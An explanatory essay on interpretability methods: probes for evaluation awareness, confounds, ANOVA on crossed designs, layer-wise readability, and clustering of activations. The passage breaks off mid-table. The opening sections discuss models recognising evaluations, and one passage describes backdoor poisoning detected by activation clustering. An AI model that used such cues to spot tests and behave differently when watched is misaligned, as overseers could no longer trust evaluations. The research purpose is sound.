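Nayan and colleagues favour the first kind of explanation for evaluation awareness in general. They report that probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 even when rewrites pushed the models' own answers below chance. But a rewrite can rule out only the confounds it changes, so a probe could still rely on a prompt's subject matter if the rewrite keeps it.

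### Better training pairs and the tests they still need

Some of the earlier evidence for evaluation awareness did not depend on the contrast that Devbunova criticises. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained difference-of-means probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using several sets of contrasting prompts. In one example, both prompts contain a question about whether the model is being evaluated and differ only in the answer, "(A) Yes" or "(B) No". Each letter was the positive answer half the time, so a probe could not succeed by detecting the letter.

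The probe that Nguyen and colleagues chose for further work reached an AUROC of 0.816 on questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which are labelled as evaluation or deployment. Prompt length alone gave 0.584, a count of special characters 0.598, and a random direction 0.517. Neither length nor special characters alone explains the probe's score, but a benchmark format involves more than these two features. Among the individual prompts they examined, those the probe classified as tests often had more structure. The probe also misclassified real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems, which is the same kind of error that Devbunova later measured.

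Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four data sets for studying deception, and it classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each as test-like. They see this as a sign that such prompts already look artificial to models. If the probe partly responds to prompt structure, these percentages are hard to trust. But the practical worry remains, because a model could use the same structure to recognise a test.

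Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, controlled the training prompts more tightly. They used 16 pairs of prompts that matched in task, style and length and differed only in how they described the situation, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At each layer, they averaged the difference between the paired prompts' activations to get a direction. In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, this direction separated prompts in the honesty benchmark MASK from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) also uses paired prompts, with 203 pairs.

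Training on matched pairs prevents format from predicting the label, but format can still differ between the test sets. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that MASK prompts and real chats differ in topic, style and length, but they consider the probe unlikely to rely on such features, given how they built it. Still, if any of these differences shifts activations slightly along the probe's direction, the test score will change. This may be why the AUROC fell below chance at several layers, especially in the Olmo models, where the probe tended to rate the chats as more evaluation-like than the MASK prompts. A random-direction control did worse than the probe, but that result doesn't show which differences between the test sets the probe picked up. Running the matched-pair probe on Devbunova's four groups would be a better test, because it would show whether the score follows context when format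 suggests the opposite label.

### Splitting the variance in a crossed design

Devbunova's prompts form a *crossed design*, in which every value of one variable occurs with every value of another. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a larger one with three formats, three personas and three levels of urgency, for 27 combinations. If every combination has the same number of prompts, knowing the format doesn't help predict the persona, so a persona probe that detects only format scores no better than chance.

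Crossing separates only the variables the researcher crosses. In the law and cooking example, multiple-choice prompts are longer in both topics, so length still correlates with format. Devbunova's design has the same problem with source.

A crossed design also makes it possible to work out how much of the variation in a layer's activations goes with each variable. Let $h_{fti}$ be the activation for prompt *i* with format *f* and topic *t*. It splits exactly into five parts:

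$$h_{fti} = m + a_f + b_t + c_{ft} + e_{fti}$$

Here *m* is the average of all activations. The *main effect* of format, $a_f$, is the average activation for format *f* minus *m*, and the main effect of topic, $b_t$, is defined the same way. The *interaction*, $c_{ft}$, is the average for a combination of format and topic minus *m* and both main effects. The *remainder*, $e_{fti}$, is a single prompt's activation minus the average for its combination. It contains the effects of every difference between prompts that the design doesn't name, such as the exact question and its length. It is not random noise in the usual sense, because in most experiments repeated runs on one prompt give essentially the same activation.

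When all combinations have equally many prompts, the cross terms average to zero and the variances simply add up:

$$\overline{\lVert h - m \rVert^2} = \overline{\lVert a \rVert^2} + \overline{\lVert b \rVert^2} + \overline{\lVert c \rVert^2} + \overline{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

The bars stand for averages over all prompts. Statisticians call this an analysis of variance, or ANOVA.

Suppose that in the twelve-prompt example, format shifts the activation by +3 or −3 along one axis, topic shifts it by +1 or −1 along another, and the remainder is normally distributed with a variance of 0.5 on each axis. These are population values, which a researcher's estimates would approach with very many prompts of the same kind.

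| | Format axis | Topic axis | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 9 | 0 | 9 | 82% |
| Topic | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Remainder | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 9% |

The ideal probe for topic ignores the format axis and checks whether the activation lies above or below zero on the topic axis. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.5}}\right) = \Phi(1.41) \approx 0.92$$

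So topic holds only 9% of the variance, but a probe can read it correctly for 92% of prompts.

The same numbers show how a correlation in the training data makes a probe misleading. Suppose that 90% of law prompts are multiple-choice and 90% of cooking prompts are free-form. The best possible topic probe for this data also uses format, which raises its accuracy to about 96%. Its accuracy would drop to 86% on a crossed set and to 74% on the unusual combinations, such as multiple-choice cooking questions. It therefore looks better than a probe that uses only topic until someone tests it on crossed prompts.

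Real activations have far more than two axes. If the same scatter occurred on all 4,096 axes of LLaMA-7B, the remainder would have a variance of 2,048, and format and topic would account for only 0.4% and 0.05% of the total variance. The ideal topic probe would still be 92% accurate because it doesn't use the extra axes.

Twelve prompts would also give a badly distorted estimate of these shares. Subtracting the overall average from the twelve activations leaves eleven independent comparisons, or degrees of freedom. One is for format, one for topic, one for the interaction, and eight are among prompts with the same combination. The scatter contributes equally to each comparison, so the researcher should expect to measure an interaction of about 9% even if there is none. Subtracting the remainder's average per comparison from each effect corrects this on average, but a reliable estimate needs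 many more prompts per combination. The correction is impossible with only one prompt per combination, because *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) shows that the highest-order interaction then can't be separated from the remainder.

### When the combination matters

An interaction means that the effect of one variable depends on another. If format shifted law prompts by 4 units along an axis and cooking prompts by 2, the main effect would be 3 and the interaction 1. If the two shifts were equal in size but opposite in direction, format would have no main effect. A linear probe for format restricted to that axis would fail on the full set, though it could succeed within either topic.

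The size of an interaction can depend on the measurement scale. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) paired each fact with each task and split the variance in the model's log-probability for the correct answer into parts due to the fact, the task, their interaction, and a remainder from paraphrases. The interaction's share grew from about 0.04 early in training to between 0.21 and 0.23 in the post-trained models. With unnormalised probabilities, it was 0.41 in the final model.

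Some variables appear only in interactions. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, gave models prompts saying that a conference runs between, for instance, January and March, and that this is as long as the time between May and a month the model must supply. The answer depends on the gap between the first two months, which the prompt never states. Every starting month is paired with every end month, so averaging over either one mixes all possible gaps equally. The gap therefore can't show up in the main effect of either month, and anything the layer encodes about it must be in the interaction between them.

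Researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on all 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 combinations of three months, in ten versions with different names, dates and words for the event. These were chosen to have the same number of tokens so that position would not be a confound. The share of variance in the interaction of the first two months peaked at layer 15. The share in the three-way interaction, the only term that can contain the answer, rose sharply around layers 17 and 18. Each version contains every combination only once, so the three-way term could include accidental differences between prompts, but the pattern recurred across the versions.

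The interactions for the other two pairs of months were also ordered by the gap between the months, even though the task doesn't require those gaps. In control experiments, Arora and colleagues found signs that this order can arise just because both months appear in the prompt. An ordered interaction is therefore weak evidence that the model is computing a relation for the task.

### Varying one factor at a time

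It is hard to check whether such an analysis finds the right variables in ordinary language models, because nobody knows for certain which variables the model separates. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial data for which they could calculate the answer. Five hidden processes, or factors, each produced a symbol at every step. Three factors had three possible symbols and two had four, so there were 3³ × 4² = 432 possible combinations. The model received each combination as a single token, with nothing to show that it had five parts.

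To predict the next token, the model has to track the likely state of each of the five processes, which takes two numbers per process. A model that keeps the processes apart needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while one that represents every joint combination of their three-dimensional states needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, down from about 100 before training. A joint representation would have needed about 135 to reach the same 95%. The main model had only 120 dimensions, too few for this, but models with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

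A low total doesn't show which dimensions belong to which factor. For this, Shai and colleagues used a *vary-one* analysis:

1. Fix the symbol sequences of four factors and generate many sequences for the fifth.
2. Subtract the average activation of this set, which removes what the fixed factors contribute.
3. Repeat with many other fixed sequences and pool the results.
4. Run a principal component analysis (PCA) on the pooled activations. The leading components span the subspace of the factor that varied.

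In the ANOVA equation, fixing topic *t* and averaging over formats gives $m + b_t$. Subtracting this from each activation leaves $a_f + c_{ft} + e_{fti}$, which has no main effect of topic. The method is most useful for weak variables. In the worked example, the format axis has a variance of 9.5 and the topic axis 1.5, so PCA on all prompts finds format first. If the researcher varies only the topic and subtracts each format's average, the variance along the format axis drops to 0.5 while the topic axis stays at 1.5, so PCA finds topic first. Any interaction stays in the data, so a factor that takes up more dimensions than expected may not be fully separate from the others.

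At the end of training, the dimensions needed for the five factors added up to 14, while all five data sets together needed 12. The subspaces thus had little in common. Shai and colleagues treat such a match as a sign that the subspaces are perpendicular, but it is weaker than that. Two lines at an angle of 45° span two dimensions without being perpendicular. Their second measure does test the angles:

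$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos^2\theta_i$$

Here *k* is the dimension of the smaller subspace and the θ*ᵢ* are the principal angles between the two. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces, 1 if one contains the other, and 0.5 for the two lines at 45°. During training, the overlap fell markedly for all ten pairs of factors, but only in the first two components of each, where the information should be according to the theory.

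The models also tended to separate factors even when this made their predictions worse. In another experiment, random tokens replaced some of the real ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are real, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and tracking each process separately loses information. The models still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, though with heavy noise they later used more dimensions. Shai and colleagues think it plausible that larger models behave similarly, but their main experiments used sequences of eight tokens from processes designed to be separable.

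In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) found a similar separation in even smaller models, with about 4,000 parameters. Each token stood for one variable and its value, which was either plus or minus. They split the token embeddings into a part for the variable, a part for the value and a part for the interaction between them. The variable part was by far the largest, and each main direction of the embeddings corresponded mostly to one of the three parts.

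Vary-one analysis, which changes one factor while holding everything else fixed, is harder to apply to natural prompts. For example, turning a free-form question into a multiple-choice one also changes its length and often its last token, so the resulting subspace reflects all of these changes together. Shai and colleagues note that varying one factor alone is not straightforward when factors depend on each other, and in those cases they identify the subspaces by regression instead.

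### Holding out whole topics and templates

Researchers can also keep entire topics out of training. For example, they could train a format probe on law prompts alone and test it on cooking prompts. If the probe still works, it has found something about format that the two topics share. If it fails, it may have relied on a cue found only in law questions, or format and topic may interact so that format has a different direction in each topic. Researchers can do the same with templates, the fixed wordings into which they insert different content. A probe that has seen "Which of these…" in every multiple-choice prompt may have learned only that phrase, and testing it on new phrasings would show this.

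For Devbunova's prompts, this would mean training on the two groups in benchmark format and testing on the two in casual format. A probe that had only learned to tell the two training sources apart should do badly on the test, but shared subject matter could still help it because both deployment groups come from ShareGPT. A convincing test needs new sources for both the evaluation and deployment prompts.

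The number of sources matters more in such a test than the number of prompts. A probe that relies on source is likely to classify most prompts from a new source the same way, so 1,000 prompts from one benchmark provide little more evidence than a single trial. If such a probe assigned each new source to a class at random, it would have a 1 in 2 chance of getting one source right, but only a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right if there were six.

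Holding out sources can't remove a confound that occurs in all of them. If multiple-choice prompts are longer in every topic and template, a probe can pass every held-out test by detecting length. The researcher then has to cross length with format by adding long free-form prompts and short multiple-choice ones. Each added variable multiplies the number of prompts. Adding a fourth month to the prompts used by Arora and colleagues would increase the number of combinations from 1,728 to 20,736. Researchers can therefore cross only the few confounds they consider most likely.

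## At which layers do different variables become readable?

After dealing with the most likely confounds, a researcher can use a layer profile to see where a variable first becomes decodable, where its probe score peaks, and how much of that score remains at the last layer. The score may be high from the earliest layers if a probe can read the variable from single words, as with the prompt's language. If the model has to compute the variable from several parts of the prompt, the score should start near chance and rise in later layers.

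### Why the peak is not where the model computes the variable

Probe accuracy can peak at a later layer than the one that computes the variable. Suppose that layer 6 shifts multiple-choice prompts by +1 along some direction and free-form prompts by −1, and that other differences between the prompts scatter them along the same direction with a variance of 1. If no other direction helps, a probe can reach an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84%. Layer 15 then cancels most of the scatter, which reduces the variance to 0.25 and raises the accuracy to Φ(2), or 98%. Accuracy peaks at layer 15, even though layer 6 wrote the format and layer 15 added no information about it. A drop in accuracy is just as ambiguous, because later layers may have removed the format signal or added scatter.

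Probe accuracy can also first rise at a later layer than the one where the model computes the variable. Earlier layers may have computed the format at the tokens of the answer options, and attention may have copied it to the last token only at layer 12. A probe on the last token would then detect the format only once it had been copied there.

Lin trained a GPT-2 from scratch on her task, in which the model chooses left or right from evidence about motion or colour. Switching off attention heads did drastic damage only in the first layer, but the model's response was easier to decode from heads in later layers. Lin suggests that the first layer picks out the numbers in the prompt and later layers turn them into an answer.

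### Syntax before semantics in BERT

The best-known claim about depth comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), which used probes to test whether BERT's layers follow the same order as older language software. That software often worked in stages, from parts of speech through grammar to meaning. The paper's eight variables were properties of words and phrases, not of whole prompts, but the method works for either.

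They expected information to be spread over several layers, and they thought BERT might discard some of it higher up. So instead of probing each layer alone, they gave probe $P^{(\ell)}$ a weighted average of all layers from the word embeddings (layer 0) up to layer ℓ, and the probe learned the weights. The gain from adding layer ℓ is

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)})$$

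The *expected layer* is the average of the layer numbers, weighted by these gains:

$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

For example, a probe might score 60% on the embeddings alone, then 70%, 80%, 84% and 85% as researchers add layers 1 to 4 to its input. The gains are 10, 10, 4 and 1 percentage points, so the expected layer is (1×10 + 2×10 + 3×4 + 4×1)/25 = 1.84. This average excludes cases the probe solves from the embeddings alone and cases it never solves.

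In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, parts of speech became readable first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Syntactic information tended to be concentrated in a few layers, while performance gains on some semantic tasks were spread over nearly all 24.

Tenney and colleagues also looked at the weights that a probe learned when it had access to every layer. For many tasks, these weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20, although the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7. The researchers' explanation is that a probe can guess many easy cases from shallow cues, while hard cases take many more layers. The expected layer averages over easy and hard cases, and individual sentences can depart from the overall order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto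 as a place. They switched to an organisation, the sports team, only after another probe had identified Toronto as the one being smoked.

### Does the ordering hold up?

The average layer for a task depends on how many easy and hard examples the data contain. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) sorted examples by context length, the distance between the first and last tokens involved in the prediction. In the 12-layer BERT-base, the expected layer rose for four of their seven tasks as they included longer contexts.

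This was enough to reverse the order of two tasks. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities within every range of context lengths, but a higher one when all the dependencies spanned nine tokens or more and all the entities three to five. By choosing the lengths separately for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 of the 5,040 possible orderings of the seven tasks, so the order is not arbitrary but depends heavily on the data. A comparison between format and topic would have the same problem if the cues for one were further apart than the cues for the other. Researchers can avoid it by comparing expected layers only between examples with similar context lengths.

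Another objection is that the expected layer depends on how evenly a task's gains are spread over the layers. *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) confirmed that the expected layer closely matches the traditional order of the tasks, with a correlation of 0.93. But the unevenness of a task's gains matched that order almost as well, with a correlation of −0.87. A task with equal gains at all 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5, although no layer matters more for it than any other. A task with most of its gains near the bottom gets a lower number. Semantic tasks could therefore rank above syntactic ones just because their gains are more even. Niu and colleagues call the measure "more of a layer torque", since a small gain far up moves it more than an equal gain near the bottom. For six of the eight tasks, the largest single gain came at layer 1.

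They also retested a claim by Jawahar and colleagues (2019) that BERT has surface information at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Those results came from ordinary probes on single layers of BERT-base. All three syntactic tasks peaked between layers 6 and 9, but so did four of the five semantic ones. The rank correlation between a task's best layer and its place in the supposed order was 0.60 for all ten tasks. It fell to 0.27 without the two surface tasks, sentence length and word content, which peaked at layers 3 and 4. Many of the peaks were also nearly flat. For predicting a sentence's tense, layers 6 and 11 differed by only 0.3 percentage points, so which layer came out best may be mostly chance.

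Niu and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits the pipeline no better than it fits syntax and semantics running in parallel through all layers. That is a fair reading, though eight tasks are too few to rule out a moderate tendency for syntax to come first. The difference between surface tasks and the rest is better supported.

### Middle layers in current models

Most of today's large language models learn to predict the next token, unlike BERT, which learned to fill in missing words. In these next-token models, the best layer for reading a variable is usually not the last. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks from MTEB, a benchmark for text representations, and found that performance peaked at intermediate depth. They advise trying layers between 20% and 70% of the way up. They also measured how widely a prompt's token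 vectors spread out at each layer. In next-token models, this spread was smallest at intermediate depth, and layers with a small spread did best, so a researcher could use the spread to pick a layer without labels.

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that also looked inside the layers. It includes more than 54,000 evaluations on nine Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The probes were logistic regressions for 24 classification tasks in 31 languages, such as identifying the topic of Swahili news or the sentiment of Kurdish text. Each probe used the average representation of all tokens in the text, excluding special tokens such as the start marker.

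Odonnat and colleagues probed the residual stream after each layer and seven intermediate results, such as the output of attention. Probes on one of these results, which they call LN2, were more accurate throughout than probes on the residual stream. LN2 is the vector $x^{l,\text{mid}}$ from the update equations, after a normalisation step has rescaled it for the feed-forward block. The table gives the average accuracy for the largest model of each family.

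| Model | Residual stream, last layer | Residual stream, 60% depth | LN2, 60% depth | Best place in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | 58.3% | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| Llama3 8B | 59.9% | 61.3% | 62.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma3 12B | 61.5% | 62.6% | 64.2% | 64.3% |

Moving from the last layer to 60% depth without changing the module raised accuracy by at most about 1.3 points in eight of the nine models and lowered it by 1.1 points in the smallest Llama3 model. Switching to LN2 as well raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.5 points in all nine. Odonnat and colleagues chose both LN2 and the 60% depth after seeing these results, so the gains could be a little smaller on a new model.

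Normalisation could explain LN2's advantage by making variables easier to read, even if the model has computed nothing new about them. It brings the tokens' vectors to a similar scale, so a few tokens with very large activations can't dominate the average. The common scale also makes the probe's penalty on large weights act more evenly across layers.

The best depth for LN2 was around 70% in Qwen3 and near 50% in Llama3 and Gemma3. Because these figures are averages over 24 tasks, they don't show whether topic and sentiment are most readable at the same depth.

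The last layers may do worse because they prepare the prediction of the next token, which no longer requires much of the information that probes test for. Odonnat and colleagues found support for this in a vision model, which they probed before and after fine-tuning it on the data used for probing. When these data differed a lot from the original training data, the middle layers were best before fine-tuning, but afterwards accuracy increased with depth all the way to the last layer. So the best layer to probe depends partly on what the model has learned to output. Alain and Bengio's networks had been trained to output the same variable that the probes predicted, which also explains why errors fell almost steadily with depth.

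### Surface properties and inferred variables

Surface properties differ most clearly from inferred ones in the earliest layers. When Tenney and colleagues probed BERT-base, their probe predicted 89% of part-of-speech tags correctly at layer 0, before any attention. A surface property can also remain readable through many layers. For example, format misled Devbunova's first probe about as much near the top of the model as at layer 8.

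Two variables that sound alike can have different profiles across layers, as in π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images, readings of the robot's own position, and an instruction such as "put the pear onto the plate". Its language model has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17. For *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations averaged over tokens to predict how much of the task was left. A probe at layer 0 reached an *R*² of 0.95, but its predictions barely changed when they replaced "pear" with "apple" in the instruction and left everything else the same. The probe was probably predicting progress from the images without using the instruction.

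They then trained new probes on pairs of original and altered instructions, labelling the altered ones as no progress. The difference between a probe's outputs for the two instructions measures its sensitivity to the instructed target. This sensitivity was near zero in layers 0 to 4, appeared at layers 5 and 6, stayed at about 0.30 through the middle and deep layers, and dropped at layer 17. The new probes were much less accurate on progress itself, with an *R*² of only 0.33 to 0.39 in the layers where sensitivity stayed at about 0.30. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the "no progress" label is an approximation.

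The word "apple" is in the input from the beginning, but sensitivity appears only at layer 5 because the model must first combine the instruction with the images. Before attention mixes the tokens, their average is a sum of separate contributions from the images and the words. A linear probe on this average can detect the apple in the instruction and the movement in the images, but not whether the arm is moving towards the named object, which depends on the interaction between the two. In the month problems of Arora and colleagues, the gap between the first two months similarly peaked a few layers before the answer appeared. Researchers using clustering have also found layers that group prompts by subject, followed by layers that group them by answer.

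Personality is another variable that a model has to infer. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-question personality test as each of 406 fictional characters and explain its answers. The answers gave each character a score on five traits, such as extraversion. The researchers put the explanations into new prompts as descriptions of the characters and fitted a linear regression for every trait at every layer. They tested the resulting directions on adjectives typical of a high or low score on a trait. At the last token of the prompt, the directions separated high-score from low-score adjectives best in the middle to late layers. Both the scores and the descriptions came from the model, so this result shows where traits are readable as the model portrays and describes them. Scores from human judges might give a different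 profile.

A property with an easy surface cue can still take half the network to become most readable. In McGovern and colleagues' results for parallel phrases in Augustine's sermons, the ranking score was 0.73 to 0.75 in layers 0 to 2 of a Llama 3 model and peaked at 0.93 to 0.94 around layers 8 and 9, although the distance between two phrases predicts this kind of parallelism even better. These results don't fit a simple rule that surface properties become readable early and inferred ones late.

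The profile was flat for narrative parallelism, where two stories share a moral but not their characters or setting. Every layer scored between 0.33 and 0.35. McGovern and colleagues interpret this as information spread evenly over the layers, but the probes may have found almost nothing at any layer. When the researchers prompted two Llama models to rank the stories directly, the models put the better match first in only 49% and 45% of pairs, no better than guessing, and still scored 0.35. If the lists of stories were comparable, the probes' scores were also no better than chance.

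### The same layer at another token

All these profiles are for particular tokens or averages over tokens. Lin instead followed several variables from token to token. Her prompts named the relevant kind of evidence before giving any numbers. From the last layer of a fine-tuned GPT-2, she decoded which kind was relevant, the model's choice, and whether each kind of evidence pointed left or right (though not how strongly). More of this information became decodable as the prompt went on.

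This order is partly unavoidable, because GPT-2 attends only to earlier tokens. Accuracy in decoding the choice at the word "motion" would stay near chance at every layer, even in a model that solves the task perfectly, because the numbers come later in the prompt. Each of Lin's published curves shows a single unit, one of the 768 numbers in the activation, so low accuracy at a token may mean only that other units carry the variable there.

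Locating a variable more fully means checking token positions as well as layers. Niu and colleagues built a probe for BERT, GridLoc, that learns how much weight to give each layer and each token for every sentence. Each task had its own consistent pattern of token positions, but the layers given the most weight were less stable. When they trained the probe to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the layer with the most weight varied widely between sentences in one run (a standard deviation of 2.16 layers) and much less in another (0.78), although only the random seed had changed. One run of such a probe is therefore not enough to locate a variable.

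A variable's direction can be more stable than the layer at which it becomes readable. Frising and Balcells compared trait directions computed from the last prompt token, the average over the prompt and the average over the response. At layer 18, the three directions for each trait agreed reasonably well, and the same was true at other layers.

### Which patterns recur across models?

Relative depth carries over between models better than layer numbers do. Tenney and colleagues found that the layers that mattered for a task sat at roughly the same fraction of the total depth in BERT-base and BERT-large, although BERT-large has twice as many layers. In the nine models that Odonnat and colleagues tested, the best depth for LN2 stayed between about 50% and 70%. Someone who finds a variable at layer 16 of a 32-layer model can therefore start looking for it around layer 40 of an 80-layer model.

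Probe accuracy also commonly declines before the final layer in next-token models, but this may not be universal. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, Raja and Vats (2025) probed three sizes of GPT-2 for whether a prompt asked for sentiment, arithmetic or a factual answer. In the largest, accuracy kept rising and approached 90% in the final layers. But the study is small, and elsewhere it gives 73% for the last layer of the same model. Vision models depart from this pattern more clearly. Across 15 of them, Odonnat and colleagues found that the best place to probe was most often the hidden units of the final layer's feed-forward block.

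Studies repeatedly find that a variable becomes linearly readable only after the model has combined information from the tokens it depends on. The number of layers this takes varies with the model and with how far apart those tokens are in the prompt. There is less evidence that variables become readable in a fixed order, such as syntax before semantics.

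## How does clustering find variables that were not named in advance?

Clustering groups the activations at one layer by how close they are to each other, without using labels. The researcher then checks what the prompts in each group have in common, so the variable doesn't have to be named in advance. A probe, by contrast, needs a label for every prompt, so it can only find variables that a researcher has already thought of.

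Chen and colleagues (2018) made early use of this idea in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. An attacker can add a small mark to some training images and give them all the same wrong label, so that the network later gives this label to any image with the mark. To find these poisoned examples without knowing what the mark looked like, Chen and colleagues took the activations of all training examples with one label and split them into two clusters. The poisoned examples tended to form a separate cluster, because the network had classified them by the mark and the others by their real content.

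### Centres, trees and peaks

*K-means* is the most common clustering algorithm. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Pick *k* starting centres, for example the activations of *k* random prompts.
2. Assign every activation to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the activations assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no assignment changes.

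Each round lowers the sum of squared distances to the centres, or leaves it unchanged:

$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{i \in C_j} \lVert h_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

where $C_j$ is a cluster and $\mu_j$ its centre. The result can still be far from the best possible one. Take the twelve prompts again, with format at +5 or −5 on one axis and topic at +1 or −1 on another. Splitting them by format gives *W* = 12, and splitting them by topic gives *W* = 300. But if the starting centres happen to be a multiple-choice law prompt and a multiple-choice cooking prompt, every law prompt is closer to the first and every cooking prompt to the second. The centres move to the averages of the two topics, no assignment changes after that, and the algorithm stops at 300. Researchers therefore run k-means from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest *W*.

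K-means works best when clusters are round and similar in size. The boundary between two clusters is always flat and halfway between their centres, so the algorithm splits long or curved groups and can assign part of a large cluster to a small neighbour.

*Ward's method* builds a tree instead. It starts with every prompt in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger raises *W* the least. For clusters *A* and *B* with $n_A$ and $n_B$ members, the increase is

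$$\Delta W = \frac{n_A n_B}{n_A + n_B} \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

In the example, Ward's method first merges the prompts that share both format and topic, which adds nothing to the within-cluster sum of squares if we ignore their scatter. Merging law with cooking within one format then adds 6, while merging the two formats within one topic would add 150. So the method joins the topics within each format, and finally joins the two formats, which adds 300. The researcher can choose the number of clusters afterwards by cutting the tree at any height. Cutting it into two groups gives the formats, and cutting it into four gives every combination of format and topic. However, the tree does not show that the law–cooking split is the same in both branches. Like k-means, Ward's method tends to produce round clusters, and it never undoes a merger, so an early mistake stays in the tree.

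*Density-peak clustering* looks for places where activations are crowded. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, used a version with these steps:

1. Estimate the *intrinsic dimension* of the activations, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which neighbouring points differ. It can be far below *d*.
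2. Estimate the density around each activation as $\rho_i = k/(N V_i)$. Here *k* is a number of neighbours (16 in their study), *N* is the number of prompts, and $V_i$ is the volume of a ball that reaches the *k*-th nearest neighbour. The volume uses the intrinsic dimension.
3. Mark an activation as a peak if it is denser than its *k* nearest neighbours and is not itself among the *k* nearest neighbours of a denser point.
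4. Give every other activation the same cluster as its nearest neighbour of higher density.
5. Find the densest point on the border between two clusters, called the saddle, and merge the clusters if the lower peak does not clearly rise above it.

The clusters can have any shape, and the data determine how many there are once the researcher has set *k* and the strictness of the last step. But the method needs enough prompts to estimate density, and the twelve prompts are too few to give each one 16 neighbours.

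### Scoring the clusters

The *silhouette score* measures how well separated clusters are, without using labels. For prompt *i*, let $a_i$ be the average distance to the other prompts in its cluster and $b_i$ the average distance to the prompts in the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

and the score is the average over all prompts. Grouping the twelve prompts by format gives $a_i = 1.2$ and $b_i \approx 10.1$, for a score of 0.88. Grouping them by topic gives only 0.02. Researchers often compute the score for several values of *k* and choose the highest.

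A low silhouette score doesn't show that a variable is absent. In the earlier example, where prompts scatter along all 4,096 axes of LLaMA-7B, two prompts with the same format typically lie about 64 units apart, and two with different formats about 64.3. The silhouette score for format is therefore below 0.01, yet the ideal linear probe would identify the format correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

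To find out whether clusters match a known variable, researchers usually compute the *adjusted Rand index* (ARI). It looks at every pair of prompts and asks whether the clusters and the variable agree on putting the two together or apart. The index subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{agreements} - \text{expected agreements}}{\text{pairs} - \text{expected agreements}}$$

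The twelve prompts form 66 pairs. If the clusters follow format exactly, they agree with format on all 66, so the ARI with format is 1. For topic, the pairs divide like this:

| | Same topic | Different topic |
|---|---|---|
| **Same cluster** | 12 | 18 |
| **Different cluster** | 18 | 18 |

The clusters and topic agree on 12 + 18 = 30 pairs. Random groupings of the same sizes would agree on 30 × 30/66 + 36 × 36/66 ≈ 33.3 pairs on average, so

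$$\text{ARI} = \frac{30 - 33.3}{66 - 33.3} \approx -0.10$$

The result is slightly below zero because a crossed design spreads the topics more evenly over the formats than chance would. With 1,200 prompts in the same design, it would be −0.001.

The ARI is also lower when clusters are too fine. If an algorithm gave each of the four combinations of format and topic its own cluster, every cluster would contain a single topic, but the ARI with topic would be only 0.42 because each topic would be split between two clusters. Cluster purity, the share of each cluster that belongs to its most common value, is therefore worth reporting too.

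### Subjects in early layers, answers in late ones

Doimo and colleagues applied density-peak clustering to the last token's activation at every layer of six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Their prompts were 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with up to 200 from each of its 57 subjects. They compared the clusters with two variables, the subject of the question and the letter of its answer. Each model received the questions alone and also after one, two or five solved examples. The researchers also tested versions fine-tuned on MMLU questions, without giving them examples in the prompt. The table gives approximate peak or typical values for three of the models.

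| Model | Subject, no examples | Subject, five examples | Letter, five examples | Letter, fine-tuned |
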